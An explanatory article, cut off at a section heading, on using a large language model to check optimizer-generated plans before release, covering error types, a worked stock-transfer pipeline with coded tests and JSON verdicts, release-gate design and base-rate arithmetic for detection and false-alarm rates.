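# Using a large language model to check algorithmically generated plans before people receive them

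## What the check is and what it looks for

A numerical planner is a computer program that uses optimization, search, simulation or a trained predictor to make a plan from data. Such programs produce nurses' rosters, delivery routes, radiation treatments and heating system settings that people then act on. Large language models (LLMs) are the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In an LLM check, one of these models, called the *checker*, reads the finished plan before people receive it, usually together with the data and the rules that apply to it, and returns a verdict. The plan then reaches the *release gate*, where it is released, held, or sent to a person who decides.

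Optimization is the clearest case of numerical planning. Someone describes the problem through *decision variables* (the choices to make), *constraints* (limits on those choices) and an *objective* (a score for comparing plans). For a hospital ward, let $x_{n,s}$ be 1 if nurse $n$ works shift $s$ and 0 if not. "At least four nurses on every shift" becomes $\sum_n x_{n,s} \ge 4$ for each $s$, and the objective might be the wage bill. Xiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Operations Research*, write the general problem as

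minimize $f(x)$ subject to $g_i(x) \le 0$ and $h_j(x) = 0$,

where $x$ holds all the decisions, $f$ is the objective, and the $g_i$ and $h_j$ are the constraints. The staff list, the contracts and the expected number of patients supply the figures. A program called a solver then searches for values of $x$. A plan is *feasible* if it satisfies every constraint, and *optimal* if no feasible plan scores better. Some solvers can prove that they have found the optimum. Others are heuristics, which stop at a good plan because, as Da Ros, Di Gaspero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, explain, an exhaustive search can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. A plan from a simulator or a trained predictor usually comes with no proof of this kind at all.

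Even where there is a proof, it covers less than the word "optimal" suggests. The manual of one commercial solver, Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes*, defines OPTIMAL to mean that the solver has solved the model to optimality, within numerical tolerances, and INFEASIBLE to mean that it has proven the model infeasible. The model is the set of formulas and figures that the user supplied, which may not match the actual ward. If the staff list still includes a nurse who left in March, the solver may well schedule that nurse, and the roster will still be optimal for the model.

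### When an optimal plan is wrong

Bad data, a missing constraint or an unwritten rule can each lead an algorithm to produce an optimal plan that nobody should release. The school bus plan in Louisville, Kentucky, seems to have had more than one of these problems. On 9 August 2023, the local district started the school year with new bus routes computed by the company AlphaRoute, partly so that it could manage with fewer drivers. Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the change led to more than a week of cancelled classes.

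The district commissioned an audit, Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, which examines the inputs in some detail. AlphaRoute apparently received a list of every student eligible for a bus, with no estimate of how many would actually ride. The district had tentatively suggested allowing 60 seconds per stop, but AlphaRoute recorded 30 in its notes, a difference of ten minutes on a run with 20 stops. Some staff also believed they had told the company to use drop-offs 40 minutes before the bell only as an exception, but the schedule generally allowed them. The finished plan had one bus, number 1332, delivering children to three schools that all started at 7:40. Presumably that broke no rule in a model that always permits early drop-offs.

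AlphaRoute sent school board members a 16-page report disputing the audit, according to Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024). The superintendent's account in Education Week (2023) was that some of the faults came from district officials, who added stops after the company had drafted the plan and did not allow for the extra time. A check would have had to cover the final plan, not just the planner's raw output, to catch those faults.

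School principals saw in late July that bus runs were too long. Several days before school started, the district's leaders had a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. District staff told Prismatic Services that the timeline left too little time to quality-check every route, which an LLM could do quickly. But the district went ahead with the plan despite the report, so a checker's flags would have had to feed into an approval step that could stop the plan.

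A missing constraint can be even harder to detect. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) audited 750 wrong solver answers and attributed 282 of them mainly to requirements missing from the model given to the solver, which still reported OPTIMAL. LLMs had written those models, so the share is weak evidence about models that human specialists write, though the mechanism would be the same.

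Some rules are not written down. According to MIT News' *Last-mile routing research challenge awards $175,000 to three winning teams*, delivery drivers often depart from the mathematically optimized route because they know where parking is easy, which roads are hard to navigate in bad traffic and which stops go together. An LLM check may not solve this, because a checker given the route and the company rulebook has no more access to the driver's knowledge than the planner had, unless someone writes that knowledge down.

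### Consistency, plausibility and policy compliance

*Consistency* means that the parts of the plan agree with each other and with the inputs. A roster that credits a nurse with 38 hours when the shifts add up to 46 is inconsistent. In accounting, *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested whether LLMs notice that a company's assets no longer equal its liabilities plus equity, or that the closing cash on the cash-flow statement differs from the cash on the balance sheet. The late additions in Louisville also made the plan inconsistent, because the stops changed but the times did not.

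*Plausibility* means that the values make sense in the world. A delivery schedule fails if it needs a van to average 140 km/h across a city centre, even when all its totals are right. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a solver's answer in which more water flows out of a reservoir than flows in. In the paper's system, one LLM restates the solver's numbers in plain language and another looks for absurdities in the restatement. The checker needs the plan's context as well as its numbers, because a real reservoir can release more water than it receives for a while, whereas an intermediate reservoir in the paper's flow problem must have equal inflow and outflow.

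*Policy compliance* means that the plan follows rules written in prose. A roster that puts a nurse on an early shift straight after a night shift fails if the staff agreement requires eleven hours' rest. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Retrieval-Augmented Generation LLaMA-4 109B-based System*, describe an evaluator that compares radiotherapy plans with the dose limits in a clinical protocol. The LLM calls a coded tool to make the comparison, then writes the assessment. The output agreed with the values from the coded modules in every case evaluated. This is good evidence that the LLM passed the numbers on correctly, but it hardly tests whether the LLM could judge compliance without the tool. A later review, *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026), recommends this separation between coded logic and the LLM's narrative.

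The coded tool is a *deterministic check*, a test in code that always returns the same result for the same plan. Recomputing a total is another. If a rule is easy to code this way, there is little reason to leave it to an LLM. An LLM is more useful for checks that are hard to code, such as applying a rule that contains the words "where reasonable" or taking account of a note in a patient's file that affects one line of a schedule.

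### Why the verdict is a prediction

An LLM is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the tokens before it. Developers first train it to predict tokens in a very large body of text, then to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people prefer. A roster, a staff agreement and an email from the ward manager are all text, so they can go into one prompt without anyone first turning the agreement into mathematical inequalities. The training text also included a good deal about hospitals, vans and reservoirs, which gives the model some basis for judging whether a plan is plausible.

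The verdict is also text, and the model generates it in the same way. Writing out pages of reasoning first or running code can help a great deal, but nothing guarantees that the model will approve only plans that deserve it. *ORSMT* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter reproduction of *Opt-Verifier* that reviewed an assignment of five construction companies to five stores at a total cost of 34. Formal checks had established that no better assignment existed in the optimization model. The LLM rejected the assignment anyway and proposed an alternative with costs of 4, 9, 12, 6 and 6, which it added up to 34 instead of 37.

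The best current models do far better than that. Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, gave twelve models medical-physics calculations to check, half of them correct and half with one planted error. Five of the models caught at least 96.7% of the errors, most of which were large, and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct calculations. These rates are impressive, but the problems had cleanly stated inputs. The rates don't guarantee that a model will judge the next case correctly, and they may not hold for a plan with thousands of entries.

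A *sound verifier* does offer a guarantee, because it is a program that never approves a plan that breaks the rules it encodes. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes VAL, the standard example in planning research, as using a formal model of the planning domain to validate plans and point out their errors. Like a solver's optimality, the guarantee covers only the encoded rules. If the encoding omits a rule, the verifier will approve plans that break it.

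A checker may miss the planner's mistakes if it relies on the same data or method. In medical physics, the professional guideline TG-114 calls for a second calculation with an independent algorithm and independent data, including verification of the inputs. Nusrat points out that an LLM that takes the inputs as given does not meet that standard. If a checker in Louisville had received the same list of eligible students as the planner, with no data on actual ridership, it would probably have made the same mistake. Mistakes that the planner and checker tend to make on the same cases are called *correlated errors*.

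### Checking, planning, modelling and explaining

LLMs have several other uses around optimization, and most research concerns those. Da Ros and colleagues reviewed 103 studies published up to the end of 2024. In 64 of them the LLM contributed to the solution method, and in 28 of those it produced solutions itself. In 38 it helped with modelling, that is, with turning a description in words into variables and constraints. Only nine dealt with validation, five of them with validating solutions, and four used LLMs to explain results. (Some studies fall under more than one heading.)

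The check differs from other uses of an LLM in planning because it can stop a plan from going out. An LLM that makes the plan replaces the planner. One that writes the model works before the solver starts, and the check should catch its mistakes. One that explains a finished plan treats the plan as correct, and can easily produce a fluent explanation of a bad roster. The distinction is not always clear. Liu and colleagues, for instance, have an LLM examine solutions, but they use its comments to repair the model rather than to decide whether to release the plan.

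The distinction matters because skill at one task is weak evidence of skill at another. Panda treats verification and generation as separate tasks for this reason. In Nusrat, Claude Opus 5.5 applied a distance correction in all 20 of its own dose calculations, but when it saw only a colleague's final number, it accepted 6 of 20 results that omitted the correction.

### Terms for the errors, and the evidence about them

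A plan is *faulty* if it should not go out as it stands, and *sound* otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a checker receives 1,000 rosters and 50 are faulty, a *base rate* of 5%. The checker flags 40 of the 50, a *detection rate* of 80%, and passes the other ten, which are *false approvals*. It also flags 30 of the 950 sound rosters, which are *false alarms*. If the gate holds all 70 flagged rosters, 930 go out and ten of those are faulty, a *residual error rate* of about 1.1%. The base rate strongly affects how useful a flag is. Nusrat calculates that if only 1% of calculations were wrong, at most 9% of the alarms from some of the weaker models tested would point to a real error.

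Papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), where an LLM judged plans for stacking blocks, a false positive is an invalid plan that the LLM calls valid. The false positive rate was 84%, and the LLM passed 92 of 100 plans. Panda uses the term for a clean financial statement that the LLM calls wrong, and nine of fourteen test runs had rates of 95% or more. The high rate means that the block-stacking checker let nearly everything through, whereas in those nine financial runs it means that almost no clean statements got through. Calling the first error a "false approval" and the second a "false alarm" avoids the confusion.

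Several kinds of evidence bear on LLM checks. Researchers can use probability theory to calculate how given error rates affect the plans people receive, but not to find the rates themselves. In experiments on planning puzzles, they can count false approvals exactly, because a sound verifier determines which plans are valid; *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) is an example. However, LLMs wrote the plans in that paper, and their mistakes may not resemble an optimizer's. Tests on solver solutions and worked calculations use material closer to a numerical planner's output, though planted errors can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Experiments that reword a case without changing its content can show whether the verdict depends on the plan or its wording. Simulations can show the later effects of releasing a faulty plan or holding back a sound one.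 Comparisons with human reviewers give a realistic standard for how well an LLM applies rules written in prose, but often use records that are not plans. Studies of the people who receive the plans can show whether an approval makes them less likely to catch remaining faults.

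## How the check is built, step by step

An LLM check is a chain of small programs with one or more calls to a language model in the middle. Ordinary code prepares what the model reads and tests what it returns. In an invented example, a food wholesaler's inventory optimizer has produced this plan for moving stock out of the central warehouse:

| Line | To | Goods | Pallets | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
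| 1 | Depot B | Tinned | 400 | Friday 10:00 |
| 2 | Depot C | Chilled | 350 | Saturday 19:00 |

The plan's header lists a total of 800 pallets. According to dispatch records, depot B gets through about 380 pallets a week and depot C about 35. Clause 7.2 of the company's handbook reads "Chilled goods must not arrive at a depot when no receiving staff are on duty", and a notice from depot C lists its Saturday receiving hours as 06:00 to 14:00.

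So the plan has three defects. The lines add up to 750 pallets, not 800. Depot C would get ten weeks' supply of food that may spoil in less than three weeks. The chilled delivery would arrive five hours after the receiving staff leave.

### Freezing the plan and testing it in code

The software first saves copies of the plan, every input the check will use, and the handbook in force. It also computes a *hash*, a short string calculated from these files that changes if anyone alters even one character. The verdict applies only to files with that hash. In Louisville, officials added bus stops after the company had drafted the routes, so an approval tied to the draft's hash would not have covered the final plan.

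The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls a check at this point *pre-execution verification*. The check requires a complete plan, which numerical planners normally supply, and allows the plan to be rejected before anything irreversible happens.

The frozen inputs should be independent of the model they are used to test. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes OPT-Kraken, a system that checks and repairs optimization models and solver code written by LLMs. It extracts the requirements and figures from the problem description alone, so that mistakes in the optimization model cannot carry over into the list used to test it. It also withholds the solver's status and objective value from the checker. For the stock plan, the same principle means taking depot C's 35 pallets a week from dispatch records, not from the forecast file that the optimizer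 read. If someone had typed 350 into the forecast, a checker using that file would count ten weeks' stock as one week's supply.

The deterministic checks run next. Code recomputes the total, confirms that both depots exist and that the quantities are in pallets, and compares the quantities with the stock in the warehouse. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a paper on LLM agents that hand work to each other, reports that its coded checks take microseconds, so there is little reason to limit their use. Here 400 + 350 = 750, but the header lists 800, so it fails the check. Code can't determine which number is wrong, because the 800 may be left over from an earlier run or the plan may lack a third line of 50 pallets.

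Failing a coded test sometimes proves that a plan is wrong and sometimes only suggests it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which deals with the commands and file edits of LLM agents, separates exact checks from comparisons with an imperfect reference, which cause all the false alarms. A system for in-car assistants in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) similarly sorts the findings of its 25 coded gates into hard ones, which always force a revision, and advisory ones, which an LLM reviews. The wrong total is a hard finding, but ten weeks' supply, against a limit of perhaps four, is advisory because a depot sometimes has good reason to stock up.

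Coded tests can do a fair amount of the work of checking whether a plan is plausible. In *OptiRepair* (2026), an LLM repairs supply-chain models that have no feasible solution. Once the solver finds a feasible solution, code checks it for wasteful stock levels, erratic orders and other signs of a bad policy that still satisfies the constraints.

It is usually better for the pipeline to continue after the first hard failure, because staff then see all three defects at once instead of correcting the header and finding the next problem an hour later. Stopping there would save the cost of running the LLM.

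### Turning the numbers into questions

A real transfer plan might have thousands of rows, so the checker needs a readable summary. Code can write one from a template:

> Line 2 sends 350 pallets of chilled goods to depot C, arriving Saturday 19:00. Depot C uses 35 pallets a week, so this is 10.0 weeks' supply. Lines 1 and 2 total 750 pallets. The header total is 800 pallets.

The summary gives every quantity with its unit, and code has already done any division. If the summary leaves out rows, it should include the number of omitted rows and their combined total, so that the parts still add up to the plan.

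Opt-Verifier has an LLM restate the solver's numbers instead, which can introduce errors before the check begins. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) show how easily this happens in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*. They asked GPT-4o for the combined power of three electrical loads. It correctly gave 900 W of active power $P$ and 913.2 VA of apparent power $S$, but it put the reactive power at 100 var, with nothing in the wording to indicate a mistake. The first two answers imply a reactive power of $\sqrt{S^2-P^2}$, or about 154.7 var.

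If an LLM does write part of the summary, code can compare its numbers with the source. Rojas and colleagues define a faithfulness score for this purpose:

$$\text{Faith} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_k - z_k| \le \epsilon_k\,\big]$$

Here $r_k$ is the $k$-th number in the text, $z_k$ is the value it should report, and $\epsilon_k$ is the tolerance, for example one cent for a cost. The term in brackets is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so a score of 1 means that all $K$ numbers match. Pairing each number with its intended value is important because a test that only checks whether "400" occurs somewhere in the plan would pass a summary that had swapped the two depots.

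The checker also needs the relevant rules. Rojas and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to split the documents into self-contained passages and search for those closest to the question, filtering by details such as jurisdiction and effective date. The prompt includes an instruction to answer "insufficient evidence" if the passages aren't enough to answer the question. For line 2, a search on "chilled" and "arrival" should bring up clause 7.2. If the search misses the clause, the failure is hard to notice, because nobody asks the checker about it and the log contains no wrong answer. If the handbook is short, the checker can compare the plan with each clause in turn, without a search.

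The pipeline then sends the model a separate question for each clause or property, such as "Does line 2 comply with clause 7.2?" or "Does anything in the notes explain why depot C should get ten weeks' supply?" If the model were just asked to look the plan over and it answered "fine", nobody could tell whether it had checked receiving hours.

Some evidence supports asking specific questions. OPT-Kraken breaks its check into five comparisons, such as whether the model includes every requirement and whether the code matches the model. When Wu and colleagues replaced both these comparisons and the extracted requirements and data with a direct request to find errors, the share of wrong outputs that the system flagged fell from 94.1% to 87.1%, and accuracy after repair fell from 64.9% to 50.2%. Because they removed both at once, it is unclear how much the comparisons contributed. OPT-Kraken also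 puts all five into a single call to the LLM, so the result doesn't show whether separate calls would do better. Questions about single lines miss faults that involve several lines, such as two lorries booked for one loading bay, unless someone adds a question about those faults.

### The verdict and its evidence

A prompt for the question about clause 7.2 might be:

```
Decide whether one line of a stock-transfer plan complies with one clause.
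Use only the clause and the data below.

Clause 7.2: "Chilled goods must not arrive at a depot when no receiving
staff are on duty."

line2.depot    = C
line2.goods    = chilled
line2.arrival  = Saturday 19:00
hours.C.sat    = 06:00 to 14:00

Reply in JSON with the fields verdict, clause, quote, cells and reason.
The verdict must be pass, fail or unsure. Use unsure if the data do not
settle the question. Copy the quote and the cell values exactly.
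```

JSON is a text format that programs can read reliably. A good reply would be:

```
{
  "verdict": "fail",
  "clause": "7.2",
  "quote": "must not arrive at a depot when no receiving staff are on duty",
  "cells": {
    "line2.arrival": "Saturday 19:00",
    "hours.C.sat": "06:00 to 14:00"
  },
  "reason": "The chilled delivery arrives five hours after staff leave."
}
```

The third option, "unsure", gives the model an answer to give when data are missing. If the notice from depot C had not reached the prompt, a model that could only answer "pass" or "fail" would have had to guess.

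Code now confirms that the cited evidence exists. It checks that the reply has the required fields, that clause 7.2 of the frozen handbook contains the quoted words, and that the two cells hold the stated values. Asking for each cell's value as well as its name is a useful precaution. *Look Before You Leap* gives a parallel from file editing. An instruction to insert text after line 12 goes through without an error even if the lines have moved, but an edit that quotes the surrounding text fails to match, which reveals the problem.

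This confirms that the evidence is real, but the evidence may not support the verdict. A checker could quote clause 7.2 perfectly and still wrongly conclude that 19:00 falls within the receiving hours. A pass is also harder to confirm than a fail, because one bad cell justifies a fail, while a pass on the whole plan is justified only if the checker looked at every chilled delivery. The prompt can require the checker to list the lines it examined, and code can then compare that list with the plan.

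The question about ten weeks' supply is less clear-cut. Someone may have typed an extra zero, or depot C may be taking over another depot's customers. A sensible reply would be "unsure", citing the 10.0 weeks and explaining that most chilled food does not keep that long and no note accounts for the quantity. "Fail" would also be defensible.

### Releasing, holding and logging

The release gate should itself be code, with a fixed rule for combining the results. A cautious rule releases the plan only if every hard test passes and every question has a usable "pass". It holds the plan after a hard failure or a confirmed "fail", and sends it to a person if any answer is "unsure". For the stock plan the results are:

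| Defect | What finds it | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header gives 800, lines total 750 | Code | Recomputed total | Hold |
| Ten weeks' chilled supply for depot C | Judgment, after code computes the ratio | 350 pallets against 35 a week | Send to a person |
| Chilled delivery with no staff | The rulebook, applied by the LLM | Clause 7.2, arrival time, receiving hours | Hold |

In the in-car system, the LLM may confirm or discard an advisory finding, but it may not overturn a hard one or add findings of its own. The ban on overturning hard findings is worth copying, because without it the gate could accept a total of 800 if the LLM gave a plausible explanation. But under the ban on new findings, this pipeline could not report violations of clause 7.2, because only the LLM applies that clause.

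Suppose the stock controller finds that 350 should have been 35, moves the delivery to 09:00 and regenerates the header, which now gives 435. The corrected plan, which has a new hash, goes back to the first step because hurried corrections are a common source of new errors and the coded tests take almost no effort to repeat.

The pipeline logs the hash, the model version, the full prompts and replies, the test results, the gate's decision and what the person then did. The company can count false alarms from the log because somebody examines every flagged plan. To find false approvals, staff also need to review a random sample of released plans, since nobody otherwise looks at those again.

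### When there is no usable verdict

Calls to an LLM sometimes time out, hit a usage limit or return text that code can't read. Response times also vary. OPT-Kraken took an average of 15.7 seconds per case, but the median was 9.5, so some cases must have taken far longer than the typical one. The company has to decide in advance what the system should do when the check returns no verdict. A *fail-open* system treats a missing verdict as no objection and releases the plan, while a *fail-closed* system holds it.

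Some research systems fail open, meaning that a failed check does not count against the output. *Signed but Not Safe* treats an unreadable verdict from the LLM checker as no flag, on the grounds that a monitor that produced no verdict would have the same effect, and counts such cases separately. In the in-car system, a coded gate that crashes is ignored, so that a defective check cannot block a well-formed reply. That seems reasonable for a conversation with a driver. At a release gate, failing open would mean that plans go out unchecked whenever the LLM service is down or a plan is too long for the model, and the longest plans may well be the most likely to contain a mistake.

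At its last step, OPT-Kraken discards a repair and keeps the previous version if the final audit returns FAIL, UNSURE or an invalid reply. The version it keeps may be the faulty one it was trying to repair. A company could similarly hold the new plan and continue with the last approved one, but only if the old plan is still usable. Last week's transfer plan, for example, won't restock this week's shelves.

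For the stock plan, the pipeline could repeat a timed-out question once or twice, then send the plan to the stock controller with a list of the unanswered questions. It should repeat a question only when the reply is missing or unreadable, because asking again after a "fail" until a "pass" comes back would give a faulty plan repeated chances to pass. The company also needs a rule for when the lorry is about to leave and nobody is available, such as sending only the lines that have passed every test. The pipeline should send an alert if verdicts are often missing, because a fail-closed gate holds back every plan when the checker is broken.

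### How two real systems divide the work

The LLaMA-4 radiotherapy evaluator, which compares treatment plans with clinical dose limits, uses code for nearly all of the evaluation. For each dose measurement in the protocol, the code divides the plan's value by the limit and multiplies by 100, so anything over 100 breaks the limit. The code then combines these percentages into a geometric mean and ranks the result against earlier plans under the same protocol. The LLM calls one tool to retrieve similar past plans and estimate the new plan's rank, calls another to list the broken limits, and then writes a short summary.

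The second tool is essential, because the overall score can hide a violation. The score is a geometric mean, which hides a large value more than an ordinary average does, although Cui and colleagues, who built the evaluator, argue that it keeps low values from hiding a large one. If nine measurements are at 50% of their limits and one is at 150%, the ordinary average is 60% and the geometric mean is about 56%, so both are well below 100% despite the violation.

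The researchers adjusted the prompts until the LLM called the tools in the intended order, then ran it on 62 plans that they had kept out of the reference collection. The 100% agreement it reached with the tools shows only that it reported their output faithfully. If the table of limits had contained a wrong figure, the LLM would have reported the wrong result and the agreement would still have been 100%. The experiment also can't show whether the LLM would notice a plan that meets every limit but is clinically poor. The researchers left a comparison with oncologists' judgment to future work, and *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* lists agreement with clinicians, together with a classification of the errors, as the way to evaluate such systems. (Cui and colleagues' own paper would fail a check of its totals. It gives the dataset as 614 plans but splits it into 579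 and 62, which makes 641.)

OPT-Kraken gives the LLM a larger role. Its first stage labels each optimization model and its code CLEAN, ERROR or UNRESOLVED. In one case, the problem described a pet food that sells for \$2.80 a pack, with costs of \$0.25, \$0.40 and \$1.50. The profit should have been \$0.65 a pack, but the optimization model used \$1.15. The system corrected that figure and the wrong profit for a second pet food, and left the constraints unchanged.

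OPT-Kraken tests a repair in two ways before accepting it. Code runs the mechanical checks: whether the edit stayed within the permitted part of the model, whether every reference points to something that exists, and whether the program runs. A separate LLM audit checks what requires reading the problem, such as whether the objective matches the meaning of the description, and returns PASS, FAIL or UNSURE. Code then checks that the audit's quotations appear word for word in the problem and that its overall verdict agrees with its verdicts on the individual points.

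Wu and colleagues ran the system on 801 models written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, of which 442 gave wrong answers. The first stage labelled 26 of the wrong models and 281 of the 359 correct ones CLEAN. A release gate that passed only CLEAN models would have caught 94.1% of the wrong models and flagged about 22% of the correct ones. Of the 307 models it released, 8.5% would have been wrong, compared with 55% of the original 801.

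Those figures depend heavily on how the gate treats models labelled UNRESOLVED. The first stage gave that label to 171 of the wrong models, so a gate that let them through would have released 197 wrong models instead of 26. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the labels as a calibrated test for errors, since the system uses them to decide which models to examine more closely. They also scored the models by their final answers, and a manual review found that four of the 359 correct answers came from faulty models.

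Real quotations did not guarantee good repairs either. In a smaller test, the system kept 47 edits, and five of them left the answer wrong. All these rates come from tests on models that an LLM had written, more than half of which were faulty. An optimizer that a company has used for years should produce far fewer faulty plans, and their faults should be less obvious. The order of the steps is therefore a better guide for such a company than the percentages.

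### The case for leaving the LLM out

Many engineers would let solvers and coded rules decide, without the LLM having any say in the verdict. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) considered using an LLM to judge plans for responding to cybersecurity incidents, but chose a coded rule engine instead. The engine gives the same result every time, records which rule was broken, and doesn't change when a provider updates its model. In plans an LLM drafted for 200 real incidents, it removed 466 actions that lacked the required approval and kept every task that also appeared in the human analysts' plans.

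Their experiment also gives a reason to be wary of relying on policy text in a prompt. Adding the same rules made Claude Sonnet 4.6 propose far more non-compliant actions and GPT-5.2 slightly fewer. The models were writing plans rather than checking them, but a checker has to interpret the same kind of text.

Rojas and colleagues turn this preference into a *solver-grounded design rule* for electricity grids. The system reports a numerical result only if a trusted tool produced it and it passes explicit verification. The LLM interprets the request and explains the answer, the tool does the calculation, and a verification gate decides what the operator sees. They write the gate as

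$$v = \mathcal{V}(x, c, z, y) \in \{\text{pass}, \text{fail}\} \times \mathbb{R}^m$$

where $x$ is the request, $c$ the context, $z$ the tools' outputs and $y$ the draft response. The gate returns a pass or fail together with $m$ numbers, one per condition, that measure how far each condition is from being met. It passes the response only if all of them are within tolerance. Some conditions are physical limits, and others require each number in the text to match the tool's value. If the gate fails the response, the system reports the failure instead of a number.

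In one test, Rojas and colleagues scheduled electric-car charging over 20 days of real sessions. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the schedules themselves, they left an average of 209 and 265 kWh a day undelivered, respectively, compared with 28 for the solver. With access to the solver, both models reproduced its results exactly, which the researchers call the expected outcome rather than a finding. This is a strong argument against using LLMs as planners but a weaker one against using them as checkers, because no model had to judge a schedule that the solver had made.

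*NutriSteppe-AI* (Salkhanova, Nabigazinova and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to a menu planner. An optimizer chooses the foods, and the LLM only interprets requests and explains the results. If confidence in the interpretation of a request is low, the system prompts the user to clarify. If no menu meets every constraint, the system relaxes some of them in a set order and tells the user. In 10,000 simulated cases, 96.8% of the menus met every constraint and none contained an excluded allergen. Code compared every number in the explanations with the optimizer's output and found no mismatches.

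Code could have caught all three defects in the stock plan. Checking the total takes simple arithmetic, and a limit of four weeks' supply would stop the 350 pallets. If the company stored its receiving hours as data, code could check clause 7.2 by comparing two times. An LLM can translate even a long handbook into code in advance. In *interwhen* (2026), an LLM reads the policy once and writes a coded test for each rule, along with a map of when to run it. It can write tests in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and prove that a test matches its specification. The LLM also writes the specification, so the proof could miss a misreading of the policy, but a person can review the code once and then rely on it for every plan. For a clear rule that rarely changes, this is better than asking an LLM the same question every day.

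Coded rules miss problems that nobody has thought to encode. Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that their engine passes actions that are on the approved list but don't suit the incident. Rojas and colleagues note that even a trusted tool is not infallible. If the demand forecast for depot C contains 350 instead of 35, the solver and any rules that use the same forecast will accept the shipment.

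The menu planner has a similar gap. Its calorie target is part of the optimizer's objective, not a constraint, so a menu can satisfy every constraint and still miss the target. The average miss is 11.6%. In the paper's example, a man who wants to lose weight has a target of 2,470 kcal a day, which includes a cut of 500 kcal. An average miss would be about 287 kcal, more than half of that cut. The optimizer also sets no individual limits for iron, calcium or vitamin D. The comparison of numbers can't catch a false statement that contains no numbers.

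When no solver exists, code may have very little to verify. For wind forecasts, Rojas and colleagues could check only that the LLM had returned 288 values between 0 and 1,500 kW. With the fullest of their three prompts, GPT-5.4's 48-hour forecasts were still off by 446 kW on average.

A company could add a rule for most of these faults after discovering them. Rules work less well for one-off information written in prose. Suppose the corrected plan sends 35 pallets to depot C on Saturday at 09:00, and on Thursday the depot manager emails that the cold store is out of service until Monday. The plan still satisfies the total, the supply limit and clause 7.2. An LLM with the email in its prompt has a good chance of noticing that the delivery conflicts with the closure.

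The company can combine designs by letting coded rules make the final decision on everything they cover and letting the LLM add holds but never remove them. Every released plan would then have passed the coded rules without the LLM's help, so the LLM's mistakes could cause false alarms and delays but no additional false approvals. This works only if the company keeps all the coded tests and human reviews it had before adding the LLM. It also rules out letting the LLM discard advisory findings, as the in-car system does, because wrongly discarding a warning can let a faulty plan through.

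## What probability theory says about a fallible check

How many faulty plans an LLM check stops and how many sound plans it delays depend on the base rate $p$, the detection rate $d$ and the false-alarm rate $f$, the share of sound plans it flags.

### Residual errors and real alarms

Every plan falls into one of four groups. A share $pd$ of all plans is faulty and flagged, $p(1-d)$ is faulty and passed, $(1-p)f$ is sound and flagged, and $(1-p)(1-f)$ is sound and passed. If the gate releases exactly the plans that the checker passes, then

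$$\text{residual error rate} = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose two checkers each read the same 1,000 plans, of which 50 are faulty ($p$ = 5%):

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 4% |
| Faulty plans flagged | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Sound plans flagged | 95 of 950 | 38 of 950 |
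| Faulty plans among those released | 10 of 865 (1.2%) | 40 of 952 (4.2%) |
| Real alarms | 40 of 135 (30%) | 10 of 48 (21%) |
| Accuracy (share of correct verdicts) | 89.5% | 92.2% |

Checker B is more accurate but is the worse gate, because it releases four times as many faulty plans. When 95% of plans are sound, accuracy mostly reflects how a checker treats sound plans, and a program that approved every plan would be 95% accurate.

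With real checkers too, the more accurate one can catch fewer errors. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two judges on a set of LLM outputs, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. The judge with 90% accuracy caught 57% of the violations, and the one with 85% accuracy caught 76%.

It can help to write the residual error as odds, meaning the number of faulty released plans per sound one:

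$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

The first factor is the odds of a fault without a check, and the second is the checker's effect on those odds. The second factor is 0.22 for Checker A and 0.83 for Checker B, so A cuts the odds by nearly four-fifths and B by about a sixth. A check with $d = f$ leaves the odds unchanged because it flags faulty and sound plans equally often.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* describes a medical test that detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people. If half the population has the condition, 82% of positive results are real, but if 5% has it, only 19% are. Nusrat uses the same arithmetic in an estimate for medical-physics calculations at a 1% base rate.

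A company rarely knows its base rate, and the share of plans flagged is a poor substitute. Checker A flags 13.5% of plans when 5% are faulty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates from cases that people have also labelled. The company can then solve for the base rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{d-f}$$

For Checker A this gives (0.135 − 0.10)/0.70 = 5%. The estimate is less reliable when $d$ and $f$ are close together. If the company believed that Checker B's false-alarm rate was 3% instead of 4%, it would estimate a base rate of 10.6%, about twice the true figure. The same one-percentage-point error for Checker A would give 6.3%.

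This analysis treats $d$ and $f$ as fixed while $p$ varies. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes that as reasonable for medical tests, though it notes that the rates can shift with the population. The rates may well shift more for plans. Once engineers have fixed the planner's obvious faults, the remaining ones are fewer and harder to spot, so the detection rate probably falls along with the base rate.

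### When a check is worth running

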